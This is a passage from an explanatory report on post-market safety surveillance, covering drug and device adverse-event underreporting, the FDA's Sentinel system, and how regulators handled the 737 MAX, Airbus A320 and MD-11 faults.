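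Researchers can also look for harm without knowing who took the drug. Brownstein and colleagues counted heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals and found a rate 18.5% higher while Vioxx was on sale. An automatic alarm would have gone off eight months after the drug's launch. But Graham's estimate works out at 16,000 to 26,000 extra cases a year, only 2 or 3% of the almost one million Americans who enter hospital with heart attacks each year. Even if celecoxib contributed, most of the rise in Boston must have had another cause, perhaps the more sensitive blood tests for heart damage that hospitals were then adopting.

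The medical records would probably have revealed Vioxx's danger in 2001 or 2002, two or three years before the drug was withdrawn. The VIGOR trial had already produced a signal in 2000, but the records would have helped researchers assess it because they covered people taking Vioxx, naproxen, other painkillers and no painkiller.

### Phase IV studies and the law of 2007

Weeks after the withdrawal, Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom (2004), in *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, called for processes to follow up suspicions about serious adverse events. The usual way is a phase IV (post-approval) study, either randomised, like APPROVe, or observational, like the search of the Kaiser records. Randomisation makes the groups alike except for the treatment, but it is expensive and slow. An observational study can include many more patients at less cost, but something other than the drug may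 explain its result.

Companies carry out many phase IV studies voluntarily, to find new uses for a drug or persuade doctors to prescribe it. Until 2007, the FDA could require a study after an ordinary approval only in limited circumstances, and usually had to negotiate with the company. That year, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act let it order studies of known or suspected serious risks, impose changes to a drug's warnings, and fine companies that did not comply. The agency must choose the least burdensome method that is sufficient. It may order an observational study only if reports and its own searches of medical records are insufficient, and a clinical trial only if an observational study would also be insufficient.

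Many of these studies finish late or never start. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed up 614 studies that the FDA had required, or companies had promised, in 2009 and 2010. After five or six years, companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth. Some delays are understandable, because once a drug is on sale, patients have little incentive to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. But people keep taking the drug while the study is delayed, so a late study lengthens the detection delay just as a missing report does.

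### Sentinel

The 2007 law also required the FDA to build a system for searching medical records, with data on at least 100 million people by July 2012. The agency launched the project, Sentinel, in 2008. By 2016 it held data on 178 million members of health plans, according to Patadia and colleagues.

The records stay with the insurers and health systems that collected them. Each of these partners converts its data into a common format, so that prescriptions and hospital diagnoses are recorded the same way everywhere. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes one program and sends it to all the partners. Each partner runs the program on its own computers, checks the output and returns mainly summary counts, such as how many new users of a drug had a stroke within a year. The centre combines these counts, which lets the FDA draw on the records of millions of patients without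 creating a national file of their medical histories.

An early test concerned dabigatran, a drug that prevents strokes by making blood less likely to clot. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding with dabigatran than with the older drug warfarin. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) reported that, in data from Sentinel's pilot version, new users of dabigatran went to hospital with bleeding in the gut about half as often as new users of warfarin, and with bleeding inside the skull about a third as often. Dabigatran probably drew more reports because it was new, whereas doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom reported it.

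That reassurance was partly wrong, because the quick comparison had not adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2015 Graham and other researchers compared 134,000 older patients matched for age and health. Those on dabigatran had about a third as much bleeding inside the skull, as Sentinel had indicated, but 28% more major bleeding in the gut. Researchers can use a fast query to show that alarming reports are misleading and still get the size, or even the direction, of a risk wrong.

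Sentinel's data have other gaps. Insurance claims show that a patient collected a drug, not that they took it, and the claims miss medicines bought without a prescription. They contain little about smoking or weight, and may omit a death outside hospital or its cause. People without insurance do not appear. Many Americans also change insurers every few years, after which the old insurer's records no longer show what happens to them. This makes it much harder to detect a cancer that appears ten years after treatment, though it has little effect on detecting a bleed in the first month.

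### What surveillance catches early

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) measured how often the FDA learns of serious problems after approval. Of 222 new drugs and biological medicines, 71 (32%) later had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind or a public safety alert. Half of the first events came within 4.2 years of approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so most of these medicines remained useful despite newly discovered risks. The 4.2-year median covers only harms that somebody found, and some harms take much less or much more time to come to light.

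RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies, went on sale in the United States in autumn 1998. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, compared with one of about 4,600 given a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the vaccine's instructions listed the condition as a possible reaction. By July 1999 the national database of vaccine reports held 15 cases, and health officials recommended suspending use. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Intussusception also occurs in roughly one in 2,000 unvaccinated babies, so a case in a vaccinated baby was weak evidence that the vaccine had caused it. The clustering of cases in the two weeks after a dose was stronger evidence. The vaccine caused about one case for every 10,000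 infants vaccinated.

Officials reacted even faster in 2021. The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February. On 13 April, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing its use. Nearly 7 million doses had been given, and six women under 50 were reported to have clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that form clots. European regulators had just linked this rare combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology, so American doctors knew what to look for. The pause gave officials time to warn that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make these patients worse. Vaccinations resumed ten days later with a new warning, and in 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another.

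Benfluorex, by contrast, stayed on sale in France from 1976 to 2009. Servier sold it as Mediator for overweight people with diabetes, and many doctors prescribed it for slimming. The body makes the same substance from benfluorex as from fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant that manufacturers withdrew in 1997 because it damaged heart valves. A French doctor reported a case of valve damage with benfluorex in 1999, but the regulator left it on the market. Valves also leak for other reasons, including age and childhood infections, and the damage may take months or years to cause symptoms. In 2007 Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, began looking through hospital files for patients with unexplained valve disease and found that most had taken the drug. France's national health insurer then searched the records of about a million people with diabetes and found that those who had taken benfluorex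 entered hospital with leaking valves about three times as often as the others.

| Product | Harm | Added risk | When it appears | From launch to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Clots with low platelets | About 3 per million doses | Mostly within two weeks | 6 weeks |
| RotaShield | Blocked bowel | About 1 in 10,000 infants | Mostly within two weeks | 10 months |
| Vioxx | Heart attacks, strokes and other clots | About 1 in 140 users a year | Any time during use | 5 years |
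| Benfluorex | Leaking heart valves | Risk roughly tripled | Months or years | 33 years |

The rarest harm in the table led to the quickest action. An unusual harm that follows soon after treatment can stand out after a handful of reports, even if it affects only a few people in a million. When a drug adds cases of a common disease, as Vioxx did, somebody has to compare the rates in users and non-users. Delayed harms are harder still to recognize, even when the disease is unusual, like the rare cancer caused by DES, because no cases appear until the delay has passed.

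These four cases don't show how much depended on the kind of harm and how much on the people watching for it. Officials were already looking for intussusception and clots, whereas Merck had an innocent explanation for the VIGOR results and the French regulator failed to act on the history of fenfluramine, a chemical relative of benfluorex. Benfluorex could have been withdrawn with fenfluramine in 1997, before anyone had searched insurance records.

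## How much goes unreported: measurements from 1986 to 2026

To measure underreporting, researchers have to count the same harm in a second way, because a database of reports leaves out the cases nobody reported. They choose a hospital, a group of practices or a region, and look for every case by reading patients' notes or interviewing patients. They then check how many of those cases reached the national reporting system. If they find 200 reactions and the system holds 12 of them, 94% went unreported.

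Estimates of how much goes unreported depend on how thoroughly researchers look for cases. If they miss some, reporting looks more complete than it is. Counting every mild rash exaggerates the problem, because regulators have little use for another report of a trivial reaction they already know about.

### Medicines

Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), gathered 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. Rates were similar in hospitals and general practices. In five studies of general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, 95% of serious reactions went unreported. Another 19 studies each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug,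 and their median was 85%.

People often multiply the number of reports by about 17 to estimate the number of cases, based on the 94% figure for unreported cases. This is unreliable because the results vary so widely. A hundred reports represent about 550 cases if 82% of cases go unreported, and 5,000 if 98% do.

Reporting rates for severe reactions vary just as widely in later studies. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel off. The national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years. Yet one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions, and 47.5% of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. A centre that studies its own severe reactions probably reports them better than most.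 The Canadian result is more worrying because severe skin reactions are among the harms that passive surveillance is supposed to catch best.

The inspector general of the US health department made a similar comparison inside hospitals, covering harm from any kind of care. Reviewers had found 299 cases in the records of 770 patients discharged in October 2018, and the inspector general asked the hospitals whether their own safety systems had recorded them. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 cases it covers, and that the answer was unclear for another 16%. The 49% was an improvement on the 86% missed in a 2012 report, cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

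According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals had recorded 94 of the 266 cases and were required to report 15 of those to outside authorities. They reported five of the 15 and voluntarily reported seven of the other 79, so the authorities learned of 12 of the 266 cases, or about 5%.

### Fifty cases for three reports

Suppose that doctors report 6% of cases, Hazell and Shakir's median, and that analysts look into a drug only after three reports. On average, 3/0.06 = 50 people will have suffered the reaction by the time the third report arrives. The table repeats the calculation for the two ends of the middle range and adds how long the third report takes to arrive if the drug harms five people a month.

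| Share of cases reported | Average number of cases by the third report | Wait at five cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 17 | 3 months |
| 6% | 50 | 10 months |
| 2% | 150 | 2½ years |

When reports are this few, chance also affects how many arrive. If 6% of cases are reported, there is a 42% chance that 50 cases will produce fewer than three reports. It takes just over 100 cases to have a 95% chance of at least three.

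### Why people do not report

In 1976 William Inman, a British doctor who had helped to run the Yellow Card scheme, drew up a list of reasons why doctors fail to report, later known as the "seven deadly sins". They were ignorance, lethargy, complacency, diffidence, indifference, greed, and fear or guilt. Inman revised the list twice, and other researchers have added to it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, used it to sort the findings of 65 surveys of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. These were the main reasons:

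| Reason | What it means | Surveys that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what to report or how | 56 | 38% |
| Lethargy | Having no time, forgetting, putting it off | 55 | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that drugs on sale are well tolerated | 30 | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fearing to look foolish over a mere suspicion | 29 | 27% |
| Insecurity | Believing that nobody can tell whether the drug was to blame | 22 | 34% |
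| No form | Having no reporting form to hand | 22 | 37% |
| Legal worries | Fearing a lawsuit | 19 | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing | 18 | 24% |
| Greed | Wanting payment for reports | 14 | 22% |

Doctors who don't report because of diffidence or insecurity misunderstand what regulators want, since Dunlop asked British doctors to report mere suspicions in 1964. But doubt about the cause cannot be the whole explanation, because events that are easy to recognize, such as falls, also go unreported. In September 2025 the US inspector general found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay (HHS OIG, *Adverse Events*).

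None of the 65 surveys adequately described the people who did not reply. Someone too busy to report a reaction may also be too busy to fill in a questionnaire, so the surveys probably understate lethargy as a reason for not reporting.

Patients give similar reasons. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 studies, of which ten mentioned ignorance, six complacency and six lethargy. Some patients thought that reporting was their doctor's job. In three studies, better-educated people were more likely to report, so a database built on patients' reports may under-represent harm to less-educated people. Users of medical devices may not know that a reporting scheme covers their devices. In *Insulin pumps and continuous glucose monitoring (CGM) equipment*, the British regulator, the MHRA, gives this as one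 cause of significant underreporting by users of such equipment.

### What raised reporting

If ignorance is the most common reason for not reporting, teaching should help, and it does for a while. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies of attempts to raise reporting. Five of them, with 21,655 participants, tested a teaching session combined with a reminder card and a report form. Reports tripled, with a plausible range of one and a half to six times as many. Reports of previously unknown reactions rose nearly fivefold, and reports about new drugs nearly ninefold. These increases matter more for surveillance than the increase in the total. Shalviri and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

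One study found that adding questions about drug reactions to hospital discharge forms doubled reporting. The evidence on letters, payments, links in electronic records and forms in prescription pads was too weak to support any conclusion. British reports rose after prescription pads began to include yellow cards in 1986, but the cause is uncertain because there was no comparison group.

The effects of training also fade. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a trial in which one medical centre received lectures, posters, online teaching and reminders, while two others continued as usual. The odds of reporting were 74 times as high in the first centre, probably because the other two reported almost nothing. Reporting then gradually declined. García-Abeijon and colleagues found the same decline in other studies and recommend repeating the training.

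Tripling a 6% reporting rate would raise it to 18% and cut the number of cases before the third report from 50 to 17. That would be a large gain from something as simple as a lecture and a card, even though 82% of cases would still go unreported. However, no study in Shalviri and colleagues' review counted false reports, so they may account for some of the increase.

### Medical devices

A 1986 audit by the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) showed where reports of medical device problems get lost. The auditors surveyed a national sample of hospitals about ten types of device, including heart valves, infusion pumps and anaesthesia machines, and asked for the most significant problem each type had caused in 1984. When hospital staff said they had told an outside organisation about a problem, the auditors followed the report from one organisation to the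 next until it reached the FDA or disappeared.

Chelimsky (1987), in *Medical Devices*, reported to Congress an estimated 1,175 device problems across all the hospitals. Hospitals had reported 51% of them to someone outside, but only 12% were in the manufacturers' central files and less than 1% were in the FDA's. Staff had made 83% of the outside reports orally, often to a sales representative or regional office that did not pass them on. More than half of the staff did not know they could report to the FDA.

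Hospitals were less likely to report a problem outside the hospital if it had injured a patient, and they had not reported the only death in the survey. They were almost twice as likely to report when a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement covered the device. Many were presumably trying to get a machine repaired rather than to warn other hospitals.

The audit covered the last year before manufacturers had to report, but requiring reports did not solve the problem. GAO (1989) found that in any given year since 1985, only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report had done so. After Congress tightened the law in 1990, manufacturers sent nearly four times as many reports. But GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) concluded that the system still gave no early warning, because the FDA did not systematically make sure that anyone dealt with the problems promptly.

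Manufacturers now send over a million reports a year, but many arrive late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.43 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, comparing the date each manufacturer learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

| Time from manufacturer's notice to FDA | Reports | Share |
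|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days, as the law requires | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* said that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline. That figure includes the reports without a usable date, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were certainly late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. As with Medtronic's staplers, missing reports could have made a slow manufacturer look safe in MAUDE, the FDA's public device database. The study could not count events that manufacturers never heard about, which accounted for most of the underreporting in 1984.

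### Aviation

Most aircraft defects and pilots' mistakes have no second record to compare with the reports. A passenger boarding Aloha flight 243 noticed a crack and told nobody, and investigators learned of this only because the roof later came off. Collisions with birds and other animals are an exception, because airlines and airports keep their own logs of them.

Logs from three airlines and three airports, mostly from the 1990s, showed that about 20% of known wildlife strikes had reached the FAA's voluntary database. Dolbeer (2009), in *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*, estimated that this had risen to 39% at passenger airports by 2004 to 2008. This estimate is less direct, because Dolbeer assumed that the reported strike rates at 27 airports with well-run wildlife programmes were the true rates everywhere, then measured how far other airports fell short. Avionics Today's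 *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015) gives an estimate of 47% for 2009 to 2013 and credits the FAA's efforts to encourage reporting.

Much of the growth came from strikes that did no damage. The share of reported strikes that damaged the aircraft fell from 18% in 1995 to 4% in 2024, according to FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States*, and the average weight of the birds fell by 64% between 2000 and 2024. The agency infers from this that people now report strikes by small birds that they used to ignore. Dolbeer advised against making reports compulsory, because a 39% reporting rate was enough to follow national trends and identify the most dangerous species. Missing reports mattered more at individual airports, since an airport that did not record its own strikes could not tell which birds to keep away.

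These figures are a poor guide to how often pilots report their own mistakes, because a pilot who hits a gull isn't at fault. Nobody knows how many mistakes pilots make, so nobody can calculate what share they report to NASA's confidential system, or how much its offer of limited immunity increases reporting. Britain's Yellow Card scheme for drug reactions has promised confidentiality since 1964, and doctors still leave most reactions unreported, which suggests that confidentiality alone is not enough. But doctors usually have less to fear than pilots, because they are reporting a problem with a drug rather than their own mistake.

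Immunity probably encourages more reporting than confidentiality does, because it gives pilots something in return for filing a report, as the warranties did for hospital staff. But it rewards them mainly for reporting their own violations, so a pilot who notices a worn part or someone else's error gains little from it.

### When missing reports hide a harm

If people report the same share of every reaction to every drug, underreporting doesn't change the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), but it delays detection. In the earlier invented example, the reaction appeared in 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports and in 0.1% of the reports on other drugs, a PRR of 20. If only a tenth of those reports had arrived, the PRR would still be 20, but the drug would have two reports of the reaction instead of the usual minimum of three, and analysts would have to wait for more.

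Some uneven reporting can also leave the ratio unchanged. If doctors seldom report anything about an old drug, its reports of the reaction and its other reports fall in the same proportion. If they seldom report a certain reaction, whatever the drug, reports of it fall in the same proportion for the drug and for those it is compared with.

The ratio fails when doctors overlook one reaction to one drug. Suppose they blame 19 of the 20 cases in the example on the patients' age and report only the other one, while reporting everything else as before. The reaction now makes up 1 of the drug's 981 reports, or 0.1%, the same share as for other drugs, so the PRR falls from 20 to 1. Waiting does not help, because after ten times as long there would be 10 such reports among 9,810, and the PRR would still be 1.

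Vioxx came close to this, because doctors rarely blamed it for heart attacks. Analysts cannot simply correct for such gaps. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a study of two decades of German reports, notes that reporting may vary with how severe and how familiar a reaction is, how new the drug is, who is reporting, and what has been in the news, and describes these effects as impossible to separate.

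## Boeing 737 MAX, Airbus A320 and MD-11: aviation's warnings from 2018 to 2026

Once a report reaches the right people, they still have to judge how dangerous the fault is and correct it in time. Aviation authorities have practised this since the Comet, yet they handled three recent faults, in the Boeing 737 MAX, the Airbus A320 and the MD-11 freighter, with very different results.

### The 737 MAX

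On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had given this new version of the 737 a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was close to stalling. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On the Lion Air flight that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manual, according to Good Morning America.

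The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. It gave airlines three days to add a procedure to their flight manuals. If a false reading made the aircraft push its own nose down, the pilots were to switch off the electric motor that moved the tail's stabiliser and adjust the stabiliser by hand. The directive did not name MCAS or require any change to the software, which Boeing had begun to rewrite.

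FAA engineers then used TARAM, the agency's usual method, to estimate the danger to the fleet. FlightGlobal reports that they predicted 15 fatal accidents over the fleet's life of about 45 years if Boeing left the system unchanged. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), they assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds.

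The result depended heavily on that assumption, because the estimated number of accidents rises in proportion to the share of crews that fail. If the assumed share had been ten crews in 100 instead of one, the estimate would have been 150 accidents instead of 15. There was also some evidence against the assumption. Two crews were known to have faced the fault, on consecutive days in the same aircraft. The first landed safely with the help of an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the second crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one failure in two flights would be 2%. Neither crew had seen the new instructions, so the FAA could argue that their flights were a poor guide to later ones. But the instructions did not make the emergency less confusing, and pilots still had to pick out the right procedure while several alarms sounded at once.

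The analysis was dated 3 December 2018, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. The agency later said it had used the analysis to validate its decision to issue the directive, according to Roll Call (2019). Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, defended the decision at a congressional hearing. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed the directive was enough.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The pilots switched off the electric motor, as the directive instructed, but could not turn the stabiliser by hand at such high speed. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

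Fifteen accidents in 45 years is an average of one every three years. At that rate, the chance of a crash in the four months after the directive would have been about 11%. It should have been far lower, because airlines were flying only a few hundred of the thousands of aircraft that Boeing expected to sell. The second crash could have been very bad luck, but more likely the engineers had greatly underestimated the risk.

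China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft the next day, and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite tracking and wreckage showed similarities between the two flights. It allowed the aircraft to return to service on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compared two sensors, acted only once for each warning and could no longer overpower the pilots. The FAA also required airlines to train pilots in simulators. Unlike BOAC with the Comet in 1954, airlines resumed flights only after engineers had found the cause and changed the design.

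The FAA detected the problem quickly but assessed it poorly. Its engineers expected too much of pilots, so the agency chose too weak a correction. In the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee's Democratic leaders also blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" before the aircraft entered service.

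### The Airbus A320

The Airbus warning was much milder. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancun to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the American investigators' records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

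Within six days, technicians traced the movement to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). These computers help move the surfaces that tilt the aircraft up and down or side to side. Airbus then had to work out whether only this unit was defective or thousands of other aircraft had the same weakness.

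On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls needed. A fast-moving particle passing through a microchip can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Designers normally guard against this by having several computers make the same calculation, so that the others can override one that gives a wrong answer. They can also store several copies of important data and compare them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said a software update had made the affected computer vulnerable.

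The exact cause is still uncertain. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) quotes University of Surrey researchers who found that radiation was normal for that altitude on the day of the incident. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system could also be the cause, because they arrive all the time. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), a software safety engineer, guesses that the update added a function that the other computers did not check, and that the software kept too few copies of critical data. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's manufacturer, Thales, alleging that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault. If the allegation is true, the failure began before 30 October and took longer to detect than the official dates suggest.

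EASA and the FAA both issued emergency directives on the day of Airbus's announcement, before the cause was confirmed. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European order the following July, describes the computer's malfunction as only a "possible contributing factor". But in the worst case, the same fault could move the controls hard enough to break the aircraft. Airlines therefore had to replace or modify the computers before the next flight, except that they could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

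About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. For most, mechanics only had to reload the previous version of the software. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work, according to Airbus (2025). The American order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), applied to 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States. About 550 of them might need a modification or a new computer. The agency estimated three hours of work for each, or $255 in labour.

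It made sense for Airbus to act on weak evidence because the fix caused little disruption. Airbus could also return to an earlier software version with a good safety record, which removed the danger even before it knew exactly how the new version had failed. Boeing couldn't do this with the 737 MAX because MCAS was part of the original design. It had to write new software and convince regulators that it was safe, which took far longer. The FAA could still have grounded the aircraft while Boeing did that work.

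Even so, the A320s flew for 29 days between the incident and the directives. At four flights a day each, 6,000 aircraft would have made about 700,000 flights in that time. Nobody was seriously hurt, but a fault that caused one crash per 100,000 flights would have caused about seven crashes.

### The MD-11

The MD-11 is a three-engined jet that McDonnell Douglas developed from the DC-10. Boeing bought the company in 1997 and became responsible for the aircraft's design. By 2025 the MD-11s still flying carried only cargo.

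On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 and the pylon that held it tore away from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft rose no more than 29 feet and crashed into an industrial area, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

The rear of each pylon hangs from the wing by two side-by-side metal lugs. A bolt passes through a steel bearing that sits inside both lugs. A grease groove runs around the inside of the bearing's outer ring, and NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that fatigue cracks had started along the groove's edge, around the entire ring. The ring broke in two, which can change how the lugs share the load. Both lugs eventually cracked and gave way.

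Boeing had heard of such a failure 23 years earlier. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reconstructs the history from a public NTSB hearing in May 2026. In 2002 an airline reported a broken ring and a bent lug. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing at once and the surrounding structure later, but investigators found no evidence that it carried out a formal safety review. In September 2007 mechanics found a broken ring and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. This time Boeing's safety board reviewed the case and decided it was "not a safety issue". Boeing's engineers had calculated that the crack would hardly grow, and that if one lug failed the other would hold.

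Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove but did not require airlines to replace the old ones. It described the new part in a service letter in May 2008. Service letters usually carry routine information, whereas a service bulletin can warn of a serious danger. Boeing mentioned one incident in the letter and left out the cracked lug. UPS read it and decided to do nothing. In an updated letter in February 2011, Boeing described four broken rings on three aircraft, but again omitted the damage to the lugs and said the failure would not endanger a flight. Airlines could still install the old type of bearing as a replacement.

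McDonnell Douglas had once taken failures of this ring more seriously. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company had called them a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin. It issued the bulletin a year after a DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed. Investigators blamed the crash on mechanics who had damaged the aircraft while refitting the engine with a forklift.

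Boeing's reassurance affected later decisions too. In 2014 it asked to postpone the first advanced inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and the FAA agreed. The calculation behind the request used data from the aircraft's certification, although a lug had already cracked after 6,058 flights. The Louisville aircraft had made about 21,000 flights when it crashed, so the inspection would already have been due under the old limit.

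The NTSB found ten failures of these bearings before the crash. Airlines had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA. Two of the failures were reported to both, and one to neither. Boeing and the FAA together had reports of nine failures, but neither had all nine. The reporting rules also made the problem easier to overlook. Airlines and manufacturers must report serious defects in an aircraft's main structure, but during the MD-11's development the pylon's supplier had classified the lugs as main structure and not the bearing inside them.

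Boeing now sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half describe potential safety issues, and only 50 to 100 lead to directives. With so many to sort, FAA staff rely on the manufacturer's judgement of how dangerous each problem is. Melanie Violette, an FAA adviser, testified that the crack found in 2007 had never entered the formal review process, and that the decision might have been different if it had.

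After the crash, Boeing recommended that airlines stop flying the MD-11, and within days the FAA issued an emergency directive that kept the aircraft grounded until airlines had inspected and corrected them. The grounding affected more than 60 aircraft, according to FreightWaves' *Part that broke in UPS cargo jet crash had history of failure*. When UPS inspected its remaining 26, it found broken rings on three. Boeing had told airlines that routine visual inspections, which took place every 30 months on average, would find such damage. Either inspectors had missed the broken rings, or the rings had broken since the last inspection.

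UPS retired its MD-11s. In May 2026 the FAA let other airlines resume flying theirs if they fitted bearings of the new design and inspected them more often. FedEx resumed flying some of its MD-11s on 10 May, according to Air Data News.

UPS and Boeing now disagree about who should have prevented the crash. Documents that the NTSB released in July show that UPS never required the detailed inspections Boeing had recommended (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*). UPS replied that the inspections were optional and that Boeing had wrongly described the failure as harmless. This defence is partly fair, because UPS did not know about the damaged lugs. Boeing knew about them, and at the hearing both Boeing and the FAA acknowledged that they had misunderstood the risk.

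### Two kinds of delay

In the table, a danger counts as recognised when the manufacturer or regulator first treated it as a threat to the whole fleet. The correction delay ends when the authorities had removed passengers and crews from the danger, by grounding the aircraft or barring unmodified ones from flying.

| | 737 MAX | Airbus A320 | MD-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known failure | 28 October 2018 | 30 October 2025 | 2002 |
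| Danger recognised | 7 November 2018 | 28 November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Detection delay | 10 days | 29 days | 23 years |
| Correction delay | 4 months | 1 day | A few days |
| Deaths during detection delay | 189 | 0 | 15 |
| Deaths during correction delay | 157 | 0 | 0 |
| Time until flights resumed | 20 months | Mostly within 3 days | 6 months |

The MD-11's 23 years count as detection delay because nobody recognised the danger, although Boeing had seen the broken parts from the start. As with the 737 MAX, the mistake was in the assessment. Engineers knew that something could fail but trusted a backup to prevent a disaster: a pilot reacting within ten seconds on the 737 MAX, and the second lug on the MD-11. For the A320, by contrast, EASA based its decision on what could happen if the backups failed.

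Regulators cannot treat every report this way. If the FAA grounded a fleet for each of Boeing's 2,000 or so potential safety issues a year, hardly any Boeing aircraft would fly. But when a backup's failure would be catastrophic, regulators could ask for stronger evidence that it works, especially if the correction is cheap. Boeing had designed a better bearing by 2008, and the FAA could have ordered airlines to fit it during heavy maintenance without grounding any aircraft.

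### What helps aviation act quickly

Few companies make large airliners, so Airbus could identify the affected software and send instructions to every operator on the same day. Countries also register each aircraft to an owner, which let the FAA send its A320 directive directly to all known American owners and operators. The Australian regulator that withdrew the ASR hip, by contrast, did not know which patients had received it. An airline would also struggle to defy a directive unnoticed, because its flights are easy to observe.

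Flight recorders help investigators establish what happened. One stores data such as speed, altitude and engine condition, and another records the sounds in the cockpit. At Louisville, the data showed normal engine readings until about 20 seconds before the recording ended, when the left engine's readings became unreliable. After the JetBlue incident, investigators could also examine the flight-control computers. But recorders cover only what happens in the aircraft. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the broken bearing from 2002, and its representatives could not explain why the company had formally reviewed some of the later failures and not others.

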